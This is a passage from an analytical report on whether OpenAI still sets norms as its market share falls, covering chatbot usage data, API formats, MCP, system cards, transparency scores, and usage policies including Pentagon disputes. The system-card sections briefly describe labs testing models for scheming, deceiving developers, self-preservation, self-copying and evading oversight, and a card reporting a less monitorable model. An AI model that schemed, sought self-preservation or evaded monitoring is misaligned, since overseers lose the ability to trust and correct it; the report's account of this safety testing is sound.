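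Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) relies mainly on website visits, which leave out phone apps. The agency Graphite combined web and app data for six chatbots and estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of all sessions in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). No rival reached 10%. Yet ChatGPT had only 57.4% of website visits that month in a similar group of chatbots. It had about ten times as many sessions as website visits, so most of its use must take place in the app.

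None of these figures covers the API (application programming interface), through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. The API is the most relevant market for a question about formats, because programmers choose the format. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) puts the API's share of revenue at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at about 45%.

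The enterprise market is also the hardest to measure. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, regularly surveys business customers. According to Nolan's February article, Menlo's survey gave Anthropic about a third of the market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. The survey points in the same direction as the revenue figures, but Menlo has a stake in the result.

### OpenAI's share fell while its use grew

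ChatGPT's share of users fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 52.8% a year later, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by the agency Digital Applied (2026). It first fell below half in March 2026. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that many Americans deleted the app that month after OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of War, and that Claude briefly had more daily downloads. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* reported that ChatGPT's share was 46.4% by May.

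Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses Similarweb's estimates of website visits for seven chatbots, shows ChatGPT's share falling from 79% in May 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026. ChatGPT regained almost four points by September, then slipped to 56.6% in October.

| What the figures count | ChatGPT's earlier share | ChatGPT's latest share | Gemini at the later date |
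|---|---|---|---|
| People, in apps and on the web (Sensor Tower) | 65.3%, December 2024 | 46.4%, May 2026 | 27.7% |
| Visits to seven chatbot websites (Momentic) | 76.5%, February 2025 | 56.6%, October 2026 | 24.7% |
| Phone apps (Apptopia, in Nolan) | 69.1%, January 2025 | 45.3%, January 2026 | 25.2% |

ChatGPT's website drew between 5.35 and 6.17 billion visits in every month from July 2025 to October 2026, while visits to its rivals multiplied. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from the 800 million that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced in October 2025. Techzine reports that in office data from 50,000 users of the time-tracking program DeskTime, ChatGPT had lost a quarter of its share even though people were using it more than before.

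Netscape kept gaining users while its share of use collapsed. The judge in the Microsoft case noted that, by Netscape's own estimate, Navigator's American users rose from 15 million in 1996 to 33 million in December 1998. User numbers and share can move in opposite directions for years in a growing market, so OpenAI's rising totals don't show whether its lead is safe.

Anthropic has passed OpenAI in annualised revenue, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. In late November, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) put Anthropic's at $81 billion. OpenAI ended that month at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier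 and 20% below what it had hoped for, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

Part of that gap comes from accounting. When a cloud company resells its models, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, but OpenAI's $50 billion figure does not include the full value of such sales. Parekh gives OpenAI about $70 billion, a figure that had circulated since September. Axios reported in October that this figure counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. On that basis, Anthropic's lead shrinks from 62% to about 16%. The third-quarter figures may not be comparable either. CFi.CN's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026) gives revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI.

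The two labs' best models are about equally good, each scoring 174 in Parekh's comparison. OpenAI has lost its lead in revenue and its clear lead in quality, but it is still first in consumer use.

### Google and Meta

Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, but OpenAI was first to turn it into a popular product. Google's chatbot, Gemini, had only 5.6% of chatbot website visits in February 2025. By that December, OpenAI was under pressure from Google, and Altman declared a "code red" at the company. Gemini's share reached 28.6% in June 2026, helped by Google's control of Android and its search engine, then fell to 24.7% by October. Google never led in chatbots and has recovered much of its standing, so it offers little evidence about what a leader keeps after a decline.

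Meta lost its lead in models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. Its Llama family led in 2023 and 2024, but Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, and Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba overtook it. Meta's consumer assistant did better because it is built into apps that people already have. In a February 2026 survey, 14% of American adults said they used Meta AI and 6% said they used Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

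Llama did set a kind of format. Programs that run downloadable models expect the weights in a particular layout with particular names. In November 2023 developers noticed that Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, followed Llama's layout but had renamed some parts. They asked the company to restore Llama's names so that existing software could run Yi without modification, and it agreed. Later models, including DeepSeek's, moved to other layouts, and the developers of the programs that run them added support for each. Only a few specialist teams had to do that work, whereas a change to the format of API requests affects every company that has built a product on it.

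That leaves OpenAI as the main test and Meta as a smaller one. The record is short, since ChatGPT's share of website visits peaked in 2025 and OpenAI has trailed Anthropic in revenue for only months. By comparison, Netscape's decline took more than six years.

### The format that rivals accept

OpenAI introduced the Chat Completions format on 1 March 2023, when it first let outside programs use the model behind ChatGPT. A program sends structured text to a fixed web address, naming the model and listing the messages so far. Each message is labelled with a role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the customer and "assistant" for the model's earlier replies. The server does not store the conversation, so the program sends the whole list each time. The reply also follows a fixed layout.

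Rivals accept this format because so much software already produces it. A developer whose program works with OpenAI can try another provider by changing the web address, the access key and the model's name. DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI built their APIs that way, and Google added support in November 2024. The free programs vLLM and Ollama, which run downloadable models, accept it too. As in Arthur's model, customers who switch supplier still add to the number using the format. The format makes OpenAI easier to leave, much as the PC standard let IBM's customers buy from Compaq.

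Rivals sometimes support a format only in part. Anthropic opened an OpenAI-compatible endpoint in early 2025, but its documentation recommended it mainly for testing and comparing models. The endpoint ignored many unsupported settings and moved all system messages to the start of the conversation. Claude's full set of features was available only through Anthropic's own format, Messages.

No standards body governs OpenAI's Chat Completions format, so OpenAI decides what its own version contains and rivals extend theirs as they like. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that wrote out its reasoning before answering, and DeepSeek added a field named reasoning_content for that text. OpenAI's format had no such field because OpenAI kept its models' reasoning hidden. vLLM and xAI used DeepSeek's field name. Compaq had extended IBM's PC design in much the same way.

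### Have rivals adopted the replacement?

In March 2025 OpenAI introduced the Responses format and recommended it for new projects. It replaces the list of messages with a list of items, which can be messages, requests to use a tool, or records of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's servers can run tools such as web search and can store the conversation so that a program doesn't have to resend it. A rival can copy the layout in a few weeks, but to match the rest it has to build its own storage and tools.

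IBM faced the same test when it replaced its PC design with the PS/2, but OpenAI made the change much easier to accept. It charged no licence fee and promised to go on supporting Chat Completions. Developers could therefore move when they liked, or not at all, and rivals had no urgent reason to follow. By early 2026 the results were mixed:

| Supplier | Chat Completions | Responses | Other formats |
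|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Accepts Anthropic's Messages |
| vLLM and Ollama | Yes | Yes, in part | Accept Anthropic's Messages |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No | Accepts Anthropic's Messages |
| Google | Yes | No | Launched its own Interactions format in December 2025 |
| Anthropic | Yes, mainly for testing | No | Keeps its own Messages format |

OpenAI then tried to widen support for Responses. In December 2025 it announced that Codex, its coding tool, would stop working with Chat Completions, so running another company's model in Codex would require a supplier that offered Responses. In January 2026 it joined Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and several other companies in publishing Open Responses, a version any supplier can implement. This effort did better than IBM's Micro Channel, but OpenAI's two largest competitors had kept or built their own formats.

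Anthropic's Messages format spread in the same period without any such campaign. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, became popular in 2025 and sends its requests in that format. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers began accepting it so that programmers could use their cheaper models inside Claude Code. The older OpenAI format lasts because existing programs use it, whereas a new format spreads when its owner has a product that others want to connect to. OpenAI still had such products in 2025, but it was no longer the only company that did.

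### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. Anthropic published it as open source on 25 November 2024. Connecting ten applications to twenty tools might take 200 separate connectors without a shared protocol, but with MCP it takes 30 implementations, one for each application and tool.

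OpenAI had tried to set a standard for the same job when it was far stronger. In March 2023 it launched ChatGPT plugins, which used a standard file to describe a tool to the model, and in May Microsoft said it would use the same standard. OpenAI shut plugins down in spring 2024. In March 2025 it adopted the protocol of Anthropic, a much smaller rival, and Google followed in April. At the time, Claude had 1.4% of chatbot website visits and ChatGPT had well over 70%. Anthropic was therefore not an early norm-setter, at least among consumers, though its models were already popular with programmers.

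On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. The fund's governing board controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects, while MCP's maintainers still set the protocol's technical direction.

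The handover of MCP changed less than Netscape's handover of SSL, after which Netscape soon lost control of the text. Anyone can write a proposal to change MCP, but a maintainer must sponsor it, and a group of core maintainers decides whether to accept it. Lead maintainers can veto the group's decisions. At the time of the handover, the lead maintainer was David Soria Parra, an Anthropic engineer who had helped create the protocol.

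Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, and the rules reserve no seats for companies. The core group has included engineers from OpenAI and Microsoft. A lead maintainer who changed employers would keep the veto, just as Dierks and Rescorla kept editing TLS when they changed employers.

Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion when it handed MCP over, less than half of OpenAI's, and it has since passed OpenAI. Its influence over the protocol has therefore not yet been tested by a decline in its business. Rivals have a practical reason to keep MCP whatever happens to Anthropic, because the tools their customers use already support it.

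## Who shapes system cards now?

OpenAI made system cards common by publishing one with GPT-4 in March 2023, when ChatGPT was by far the leading chatbot. It had taken the idea from Google's researchers and from Meta, and rivals have since added much of what the cards now contain. Labs were free to ignore the practice, and a few did for a time.

### Where the form came from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page "model card" with each trained model. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. Researchers had recently shown that commercial face recognition made more errors on darker-skinned women, which was discovered only after the products were in use. The card was therefore meant mainly to show how well a model worked for different groups, including combinations such as age and race. It had nine sections,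 including intended uses and caveats. The paper accepted that companies might not be able to describe their training data.

Model cards became routine, but many developers left out the parts that the inventors of model cards considered most important. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards on Hugging Face. Developers usually filled in the section on training but often skipped evaluation and limitations.

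In early 2022 the name "system card" appeared on three kinds of document. Meta used it first, on 23 February. Its *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argued that a model card gives an incomplete picture, because the same image classifier may help one product remove harmful posts and another recommend posts. Meta's pilot card explained to ordinary users how Instagram orders their feed. In March, Gursoy and Kakadiaris's *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (2022) gave the name to a scorecard with 56 criteria, which auditors would use to grade software that informs decisions about matters such as bail or credit.

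OpenAI released its version in April, with the image generator DALL·E 2. An article in the AI Incident Database calls the document "Risks and Limitations", but OpenAI stored it in a file named "system-card" and later called it a system card. One danger listed in the document was that a successful demonstration might lead others to invest more in the technology.

The GPT-4 card applied this approach to a much more capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the card, covers risks such as disinformation, cyberattacks and weapons, and what the company did about them. For example, OpenAI made the model 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content. The report lists about 40 outsiders who helped test the model, and it cites both the Google paper and Meta's post.

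OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) also acknowledges earlier model cards and system cards. It shows why OpenAI documented more than the model, since many of the safeguards were outside the image generator. For instance, ChatGPT rewrote users' requests before passing them on, and separate filters checked the finished pictures.

Credit for the system card is divided. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the concept, while Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, writes that GPT-4's card helped to establish the genre. Meta has published 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram features, and it updated the one for its *Instagram Feed AI system* in June 2026. But the cards that AI labs publish with new models follow OpenAI's version. Anthropic called its documents model cards until February 2025, when it switched to OpenAI's term. Google still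 uses the term "model card".

### Which lab added what

The table shows which lab's card first contained each of five kinds of information, and when rivals' cards clearly had it too. Some dates depend on how much detail a card needs to count as covering a topic.

| What the card reports | First card | Rivals that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by outsiders | OpenAI, DALL·E 2, April 2022 | Google by December 2023, Anthropic by June 2024 |
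| Dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | OpenAI, GPT-4, March 2023 | Anthropic by March 2024, Google by May 2024 |
| A risk level under the company's own safety framework | Anthropic, Claude 3, March 2024 | OpenAI in August 2024, Google by April 2025, Meta in 2026 |
| Tests for scheming, in which a model deceives its developer to pursue its own goals | OpenAI, o1, September 2024 | Google in April 2025, Anthropic in May 2025 |
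| Model welfare, or whether the model may have interests that matter morally | Anthropic, Claude 4, May 2025 | Neither OpenAI nor Google by the end of 2025 |

OpenAI's rivals took about a year to follow it in testing for dangerous capabilities, but only seven or eight months on scheming. OpenAI took five months to follow Anthropic on risk levels. Five topics are too few to establish a trend, and the labs may have responded independently to the same new risks.

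Outside testers also carried methods from one lab to another. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help. Its testing team later became METR, an independent organisation, which evaluated OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Apollo Research ran the scheming tests for o1 and later tested o3 and Claude Opus 4. Like the typists who took QWERTY from one office to the next, these testers did not depend on any one lab's success.

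System cards can report quite different things on the same subject. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven labs' documents in July 2025. It called the roughly 30-page alignment assessment in Claude 4's card the first comprehensive one in the industry. Anthropic had looked for hidden goals, sabotage, flattery and attempts at self-preservation, among other things. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro covered whether the model could evade oversight, but not whether it tended to. OpenAI's card for o3 relied on Apollo for this topic. Meta's card for Llama 4 mentioned the company's tests for help with cyberattacks, but gave no results.

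Samadi thinks the strongest cards let an outsider follow the reasoning from a test result to the decision to release. Anthropic reported in Claude 4's card that it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons. Meta's 2026 report on Muse Spark rated the risks before and after safeguards separately. A single label is easier to remember but less informative. A reader who saw only GPT-4o's overall rating of "medium" would not know that it came from persuasion alone and that the model scored lower on everything else.

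### What length shows

The assessment in Anthropic's system cards grew from six pages for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 to more than 200 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026). The Mythos Preview card included a psychologist's analysis and the model's responses to an irritating, repetitive prompt. By June 2026, the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had reached 319 pages.

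The comparison with 2024 exaggerates the growth, because the Claude 3.5 document was an addendum to Claude 3's card of about 40 pages. Even so, Anthropic's cards grew several times longer in two years, and by mid-2025 they were far longer than anyone else's. The Future of Life Institute counted 122 pages for Claude 4, 31.5 for o3 and o4-mini, 17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14.5 for Llama 4.

Page counts are a poor guide to how much outsiders can check. In the institute's count, OpenAI gave five of its 31.5 pages to evaluations by external organisations, and Anthropic gave two of its 122. DeepSeek's 22-page report on its R1 model contained nothing on safety evaluations. Page counts also rise as models become more capable and need more tests.

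A long card may even be harder to use. Samadi argues that length "can create its own opacity", and a review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, supports this. Its writer, who routinely reads these cards in full detail, admitted skipping parts of the 319-page card and whatever had changed little since earlier ones. One clear benefit of length is that specific claims can be found wrong and corrected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models has a public list of corrections, dated two days after publication, that includes mislabelled charts and a wrongly reported test setting.

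### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that it would be open about how it assessed severe risks. The company regarded the release as experimental and planned to publish a card when the model became generally available. After critics objected, it published a six-page card in mid-April and soon expanded it. The version that the Future of Life Institute reviewed had 17 pages, eight of them on severe risks, but Google was still calling the model a "Preview" and withholding its full technical report, which came out in June.

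In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its promise. The promise was voluntary, so Google faced no formal penalty, but it did document its next major model more fully. For Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, it published a short model card, a separate report on severe risks and an explanation of its methods. Samadi finds the three documents together much more convincing than the card alone, but warns that most readers may see only the card.

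OpenAI and xAI also had gaps in their system cards in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced available). The institute found no card for xAI's Grok 3, and xAI published Grok 4's card about six weeks after releasing the model. Each company decided for itself whether a release needed a card, and a label such as "preview" was enough to postpone it. Twitter's transparency reports lapsed even more easily, but far fewer people were waiting to read them.

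### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the best measure of how much AI companies disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores, which rose by almost ten points on average as a result.

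The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, and disclosed six things that no other company did. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses, came next. The market leaders were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

Among the six companies in all three editions of the index, OpenAI ranked second in 2023 and second-to-last in 2025, and Meta fell from first to last. The average score across all companies rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, partly because the researchers added 55 new indicators and made others stricter. But each year's rankings compare companies on the same test, and some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer reported the energy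 it used for training.

OpenAI may also have helped to spread the habit of withholding information about models. Its GPT-4 report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Two years later, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. Rivals had their own commercial reasons for secrecy and may not have copied OpenAI, but they clearly felt little pressure to disclose more.

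Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a low ranking and gain little from a high one. The five in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the exact middle of the table. They have not followed IBM's example. In Microsoft's and Compaq's day, IBM lost control of a design that everyone wanted to copy, but few rivals want to copy its practice in AI. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's argument that managers copy organisations that look successful, since IBM's models have a small market share.

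The index is an imperfect measure of system cards because many of its indicators cover matters that cards rarely include, such as usage by country and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI's cards could therefore improve while its score fell. But on the matters that both the index and the cards cover, Anthropic was ahead. It disclosed all but two of the items that OpenAI did, along with others that OpenAI did not.

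### What the law now requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires a public report with each new frontier model. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused.

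| Duty | Who sees the result | Closest earlier format |
|---|---|---|
| California: release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer | The public | Google's model card |
| California, for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue: summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers | The public | OpenAI's GPT-4 card, with Anthropic's link to a safety framework |
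| EU Code: a standard form on design, training, data and energy use | The EU's AI Office on request, and companies that build on the model, which get part of it | Google's model card, with much more on training |
| EU Code, for the most capable models: a report that justifies the release | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Claude 4's card and Meta's Muse Spark report |

California's law openly builds on existing practice by letting developers include the required information in a larger document, with system cards and model cards given as examples. The EU Code also calls for companies to argue that the remaining risks are acceptable, which most cards did not do in 2023. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it complies with both sets of rules, OpenAI promises to provide this justification and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which it might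 no longer hold. OpenAI now writes partly to a specification drawn up by others, though its own documents helped to inspire it.

The new rules address only some of the gaps seen in 2025. California requires a lab to publish the report by the time it releases a model, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so publishing weeks late is now illegal. But access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model does not count as a release, and a company might try to describe an early preview that way. The EU's full report goes to officials, so the public may learn less from it than from a good system card.

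### Does OpenAI still lead?

OpenAI still publishes detailed cards and still adds to them. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which the new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous one. The card itself, from September 2026, also includes a result that a company would have left out if it saw its cards only as advertising. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less "monitorable" than its predecessor, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect from the model's actions and reasoning.

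OpenAI often writes less for smaller releases. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2 as an addition to earlier cards because the safeguards were largely the same. This avoids repetition, but readers need several documents to get the full picture. Anthropic published full cards in June, July and September 2026, including its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which it considered no more capable overall than a model it already sold.

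Anthropic has had more influence than OpenAI on what the longest cards contain since 2024, and this change began before OpenAI's market share fell. When Anthropic published its alignment and welfare assessments in May 2025, ChatGPT had 79% of visits to the main chatbot websites. Netscape also began to lose control over the text of SSL while it still led the browser market. Anthropic gained its influence much as IBM did over ARIA, by doing more of the work than companies with far more users. But it cannot make other companies follow, and OpenAI and Google left model welfare out of their cards in 2025.

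No standards body decides what belongs in a system card. *Blueprints of Trust* recommends a common format so that buyers can compare models, but for now anyone who wants a comparison has to make it by hand, as the Future of Life Institute did. The legal minimum is also far below current practice, since OpenAI or Anthropic could replace its next card with a few pages of summaries and still comply with California's law.

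## Do AI usage policies still follow the labs that wrote them first?

Unlike a system card, a usage policy binds a lab's customers because it is part of their contract. Businesses that signed up under OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) also accepted the company's usage policies. Web hosts and internet providers had similar rules long before AI labs did. OpenAI was the first lab to need such rules for a large language model, because in 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. It has since dropped or rewritten most of its early rules.

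Labs can enforce these policies because customers' requests run on the labs' own computers. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to its help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn customers, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. That total includes bans for breaking other terms, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it, so it does not measure how often people break the usage policy.

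### When OpenAI approved every application

In 2021, developers needed OpenAI's approval to release a product built on GPT-3. Packt's *Going live*, a chapter in a developers' handbook, explains that OpenAI counted an application as live once it had more than five users, even if they all worked at the developer's company. Developers had to submit the application for review before going beyond five users. If they didn't, OpenAI could revoke their access key without warning and permanently block their account. OpenAI's published guidelines helped developers predict the outcome, but according to Packt's *Understanding use case guidelines*, only the review would settle it. In February 2021, OpenAI made clear that it would not allow generators of tweets or Instagram posts.

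OpenAI then dismantled the system in stages. It ended the waiting list for new developers in November 2021, crediting progress on safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). In October 2022 it let developers launch without waiting for approval, and on 9 November it stopped requiring them to register applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. ChatGPT came out three weeks later. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers recalled long delays under the old rules. One still worried about spending months on a product and then learning that it broke the rules.

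Experience may also have shown the limits of judging products in advance. OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. It had focused on disinformation campaigns, but also found people generating spam for dubious medical products.

On 2 June 2022 OpenAI and two smaller rivals, Cohere of Canada and AI21 Labs of Israel, published the *Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment*. They urged providers to publish usage guidelines that prohibit serious harm, such as fraud and "astroturfing" (faked grassroots support), to build systems to enforce those guidelines, and to treat the people who review model outputs with respect. VentureBeat's *What development of LLM best practices from Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs* lists Anthropic and Google's cloud business among the supporters. Setting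 an example was an explicit aim in the field at the time. Slator's *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022* (2022) quotes a 2021 article by Alex Tamkin and Anthropic's Deep Ganguli, which urged the leading developers to "set norms and guidelines that others may follow".

Other companies followed the joint statement's general advice. Google published a usage policy for generative AI in March 2023, and Meta attached one to its Llama 2 model that July. But the statement also listed approving applications before launch as a possible safeguard, and OpenAI dropped that practice five months after the statement was published.

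Prior approval has since returned for riskier uses. OpenAI now requires it for national security and law enforcement work, and for services that resell direct access to its models. Security and life science researchers can apply to Anthropic for looser safeguards. Most developers now need permission only for unusual products, while in 2021 they needed it for almost any product.

### What the four policies forbid

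By 2024 usage policies were common but varied widely. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) examined the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. Some developers had a separate policy, while others put the rules in a model's licence or their general terms of service. Developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules.

The largest American labs agree on the most obvious harms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all forbid child sexual abuse material, fraud, spam, malware, harassment and the promotion of self-harm. Most of this is illegal in many countries or would embarrass any provider, so agreement on it is weak evidence that one lab copied another. The four differ more on other subjects:

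| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not named | Forbidden |
| Military work | Needs approval | Weapons and battlefield management forbidden, unless a government contract differs | Not named | Forbidden, with exceptions |
| Sexually explicit content about adults | Forbidden if violent or non-consensual | Forbidden | Forbidden | No general ban |
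| Political campaigning | Forbidden | Allowed if not deceptive | Allowed if not deceptive | Not named |
| High-stakes decisions without human review | Forbidden | Forbidden, except some favourable decisions | Forbidden if they harm a person's rights | No general rule |
| Abuse of the model itself | Not named | Forbidden if sustained and needless | Not named | Not named |

The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Anthropic's current policy with Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*. Meta largely kept the Llama 2 prohibitions for later Llama models. Google's policy is by far the shortest, and it allows exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A use that a policy does not name may still break a more general rule or the law.

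Some of Meta's wording closely resembles OpenAI's. OpenAI's policy of early 2023 listed physically dangerous activities, including weapons development, "military and warfare", the operation of critical infrastructure, and self-harm "such as suicide, cutting, and eating disorders". Meta's list for Llama 2, published a few months later, covers the same four subjects and gives the same three examples of self-harm in the same order. Meta may have copied OpenAI, or both may have drawn on the rules of social media platforms, but the overlap is too close to be a coincidence.

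Newer wording in AI usage policies comes from the law. OpenAI forbids inferring people's emotions at work or in education except for medical or safety reasons, and Anthropic forbids sorting people by biometric data to infer their trade union membership or religious beliefs. Both rules closely follow the list of banned practices in the EU's AI Act. On 29 January 2025, four days before those bans took effect, OpenAI updated its policy to reflect "applicable laws".

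The labs also share a rule that protects their own business. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models to help train substitutes. Anthropic forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without permission, and Meta's terms for its newer, hosted models include a similar ban on competing models. Every lab has its own reason to want such a rule, so it could spread without any lab leading.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's election policies are diverging. OpenAI still bans political campaigning outright, while Anthropic dropped its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterm elections. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reported the targeting change, and the policy text supports that account. In the trade press, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel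 behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026) described the same update as a tightening ahead of the midterms. However, the policy's new section on fake accounts and news sites brought together restrictions that Anthropic already had.

### Military use and the Pentagon

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI rewrote its usage policy, removing the ban on military and warfare uses but keeping the ban on weapons. In its changelog, OpenAI mentioned only greater clarity and more specific guidance. According to Sumability's *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes*, a brief news summary, the company wanted to allow work such as cybersecurity tools for critical infrastructure.

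Meta has kept its written ban on military uses but no longer applies it to some defence customers. In November 2024 it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, and reportedly to agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Startup Daily. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2025, still prohibits military uses. If Meta did take this wording from OpenAI, it has kept it longer than OpenAI did, but the ban no longer covers the customers it most obviously concerned.

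Anthropic's policy lets the company agree with a government on restrictions that differ from its general rules if it judges the safeguards adequate. By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were all working closely with the Pentagon, according to contract records that The Intercept sued to obtain (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

In the dispute that followed, Anthropic was willing to let the military use Claude, except for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon demanded every lawful use, on the view that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. The contract that collapsed was worth $200 million, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, reports that emails released by a court between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's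 Emil Michael confirm that the two sides were fighting over these limits and not over access.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026), which sides firmly with the company, describes the designation as punishment for modest ethical guidelines.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. Its red lines were mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. It also criticised labs that relied mainly on usage policies for safety in classified work.

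Two of OpenAI's red lines are close to Anthropic's, but the contract gave them less force. The passage OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes and ruled out directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control, and the government can change both the law and the policy. OpenAI's later principles for national security work do not exclude offensive operations or targeting. They require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, which need not mean that a human decides every action. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has long used almost the same phrase.

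OpenAI defends this approach on democratic grounds, arguing that accountable institutions rather than a small group of private actors should decide how governments use AI. Anthropic bases its case on the harm these two uses could do even where the law permits them. The companies disagree partly about whether existing law adequately limits a technology that lawmakers did not foresee.

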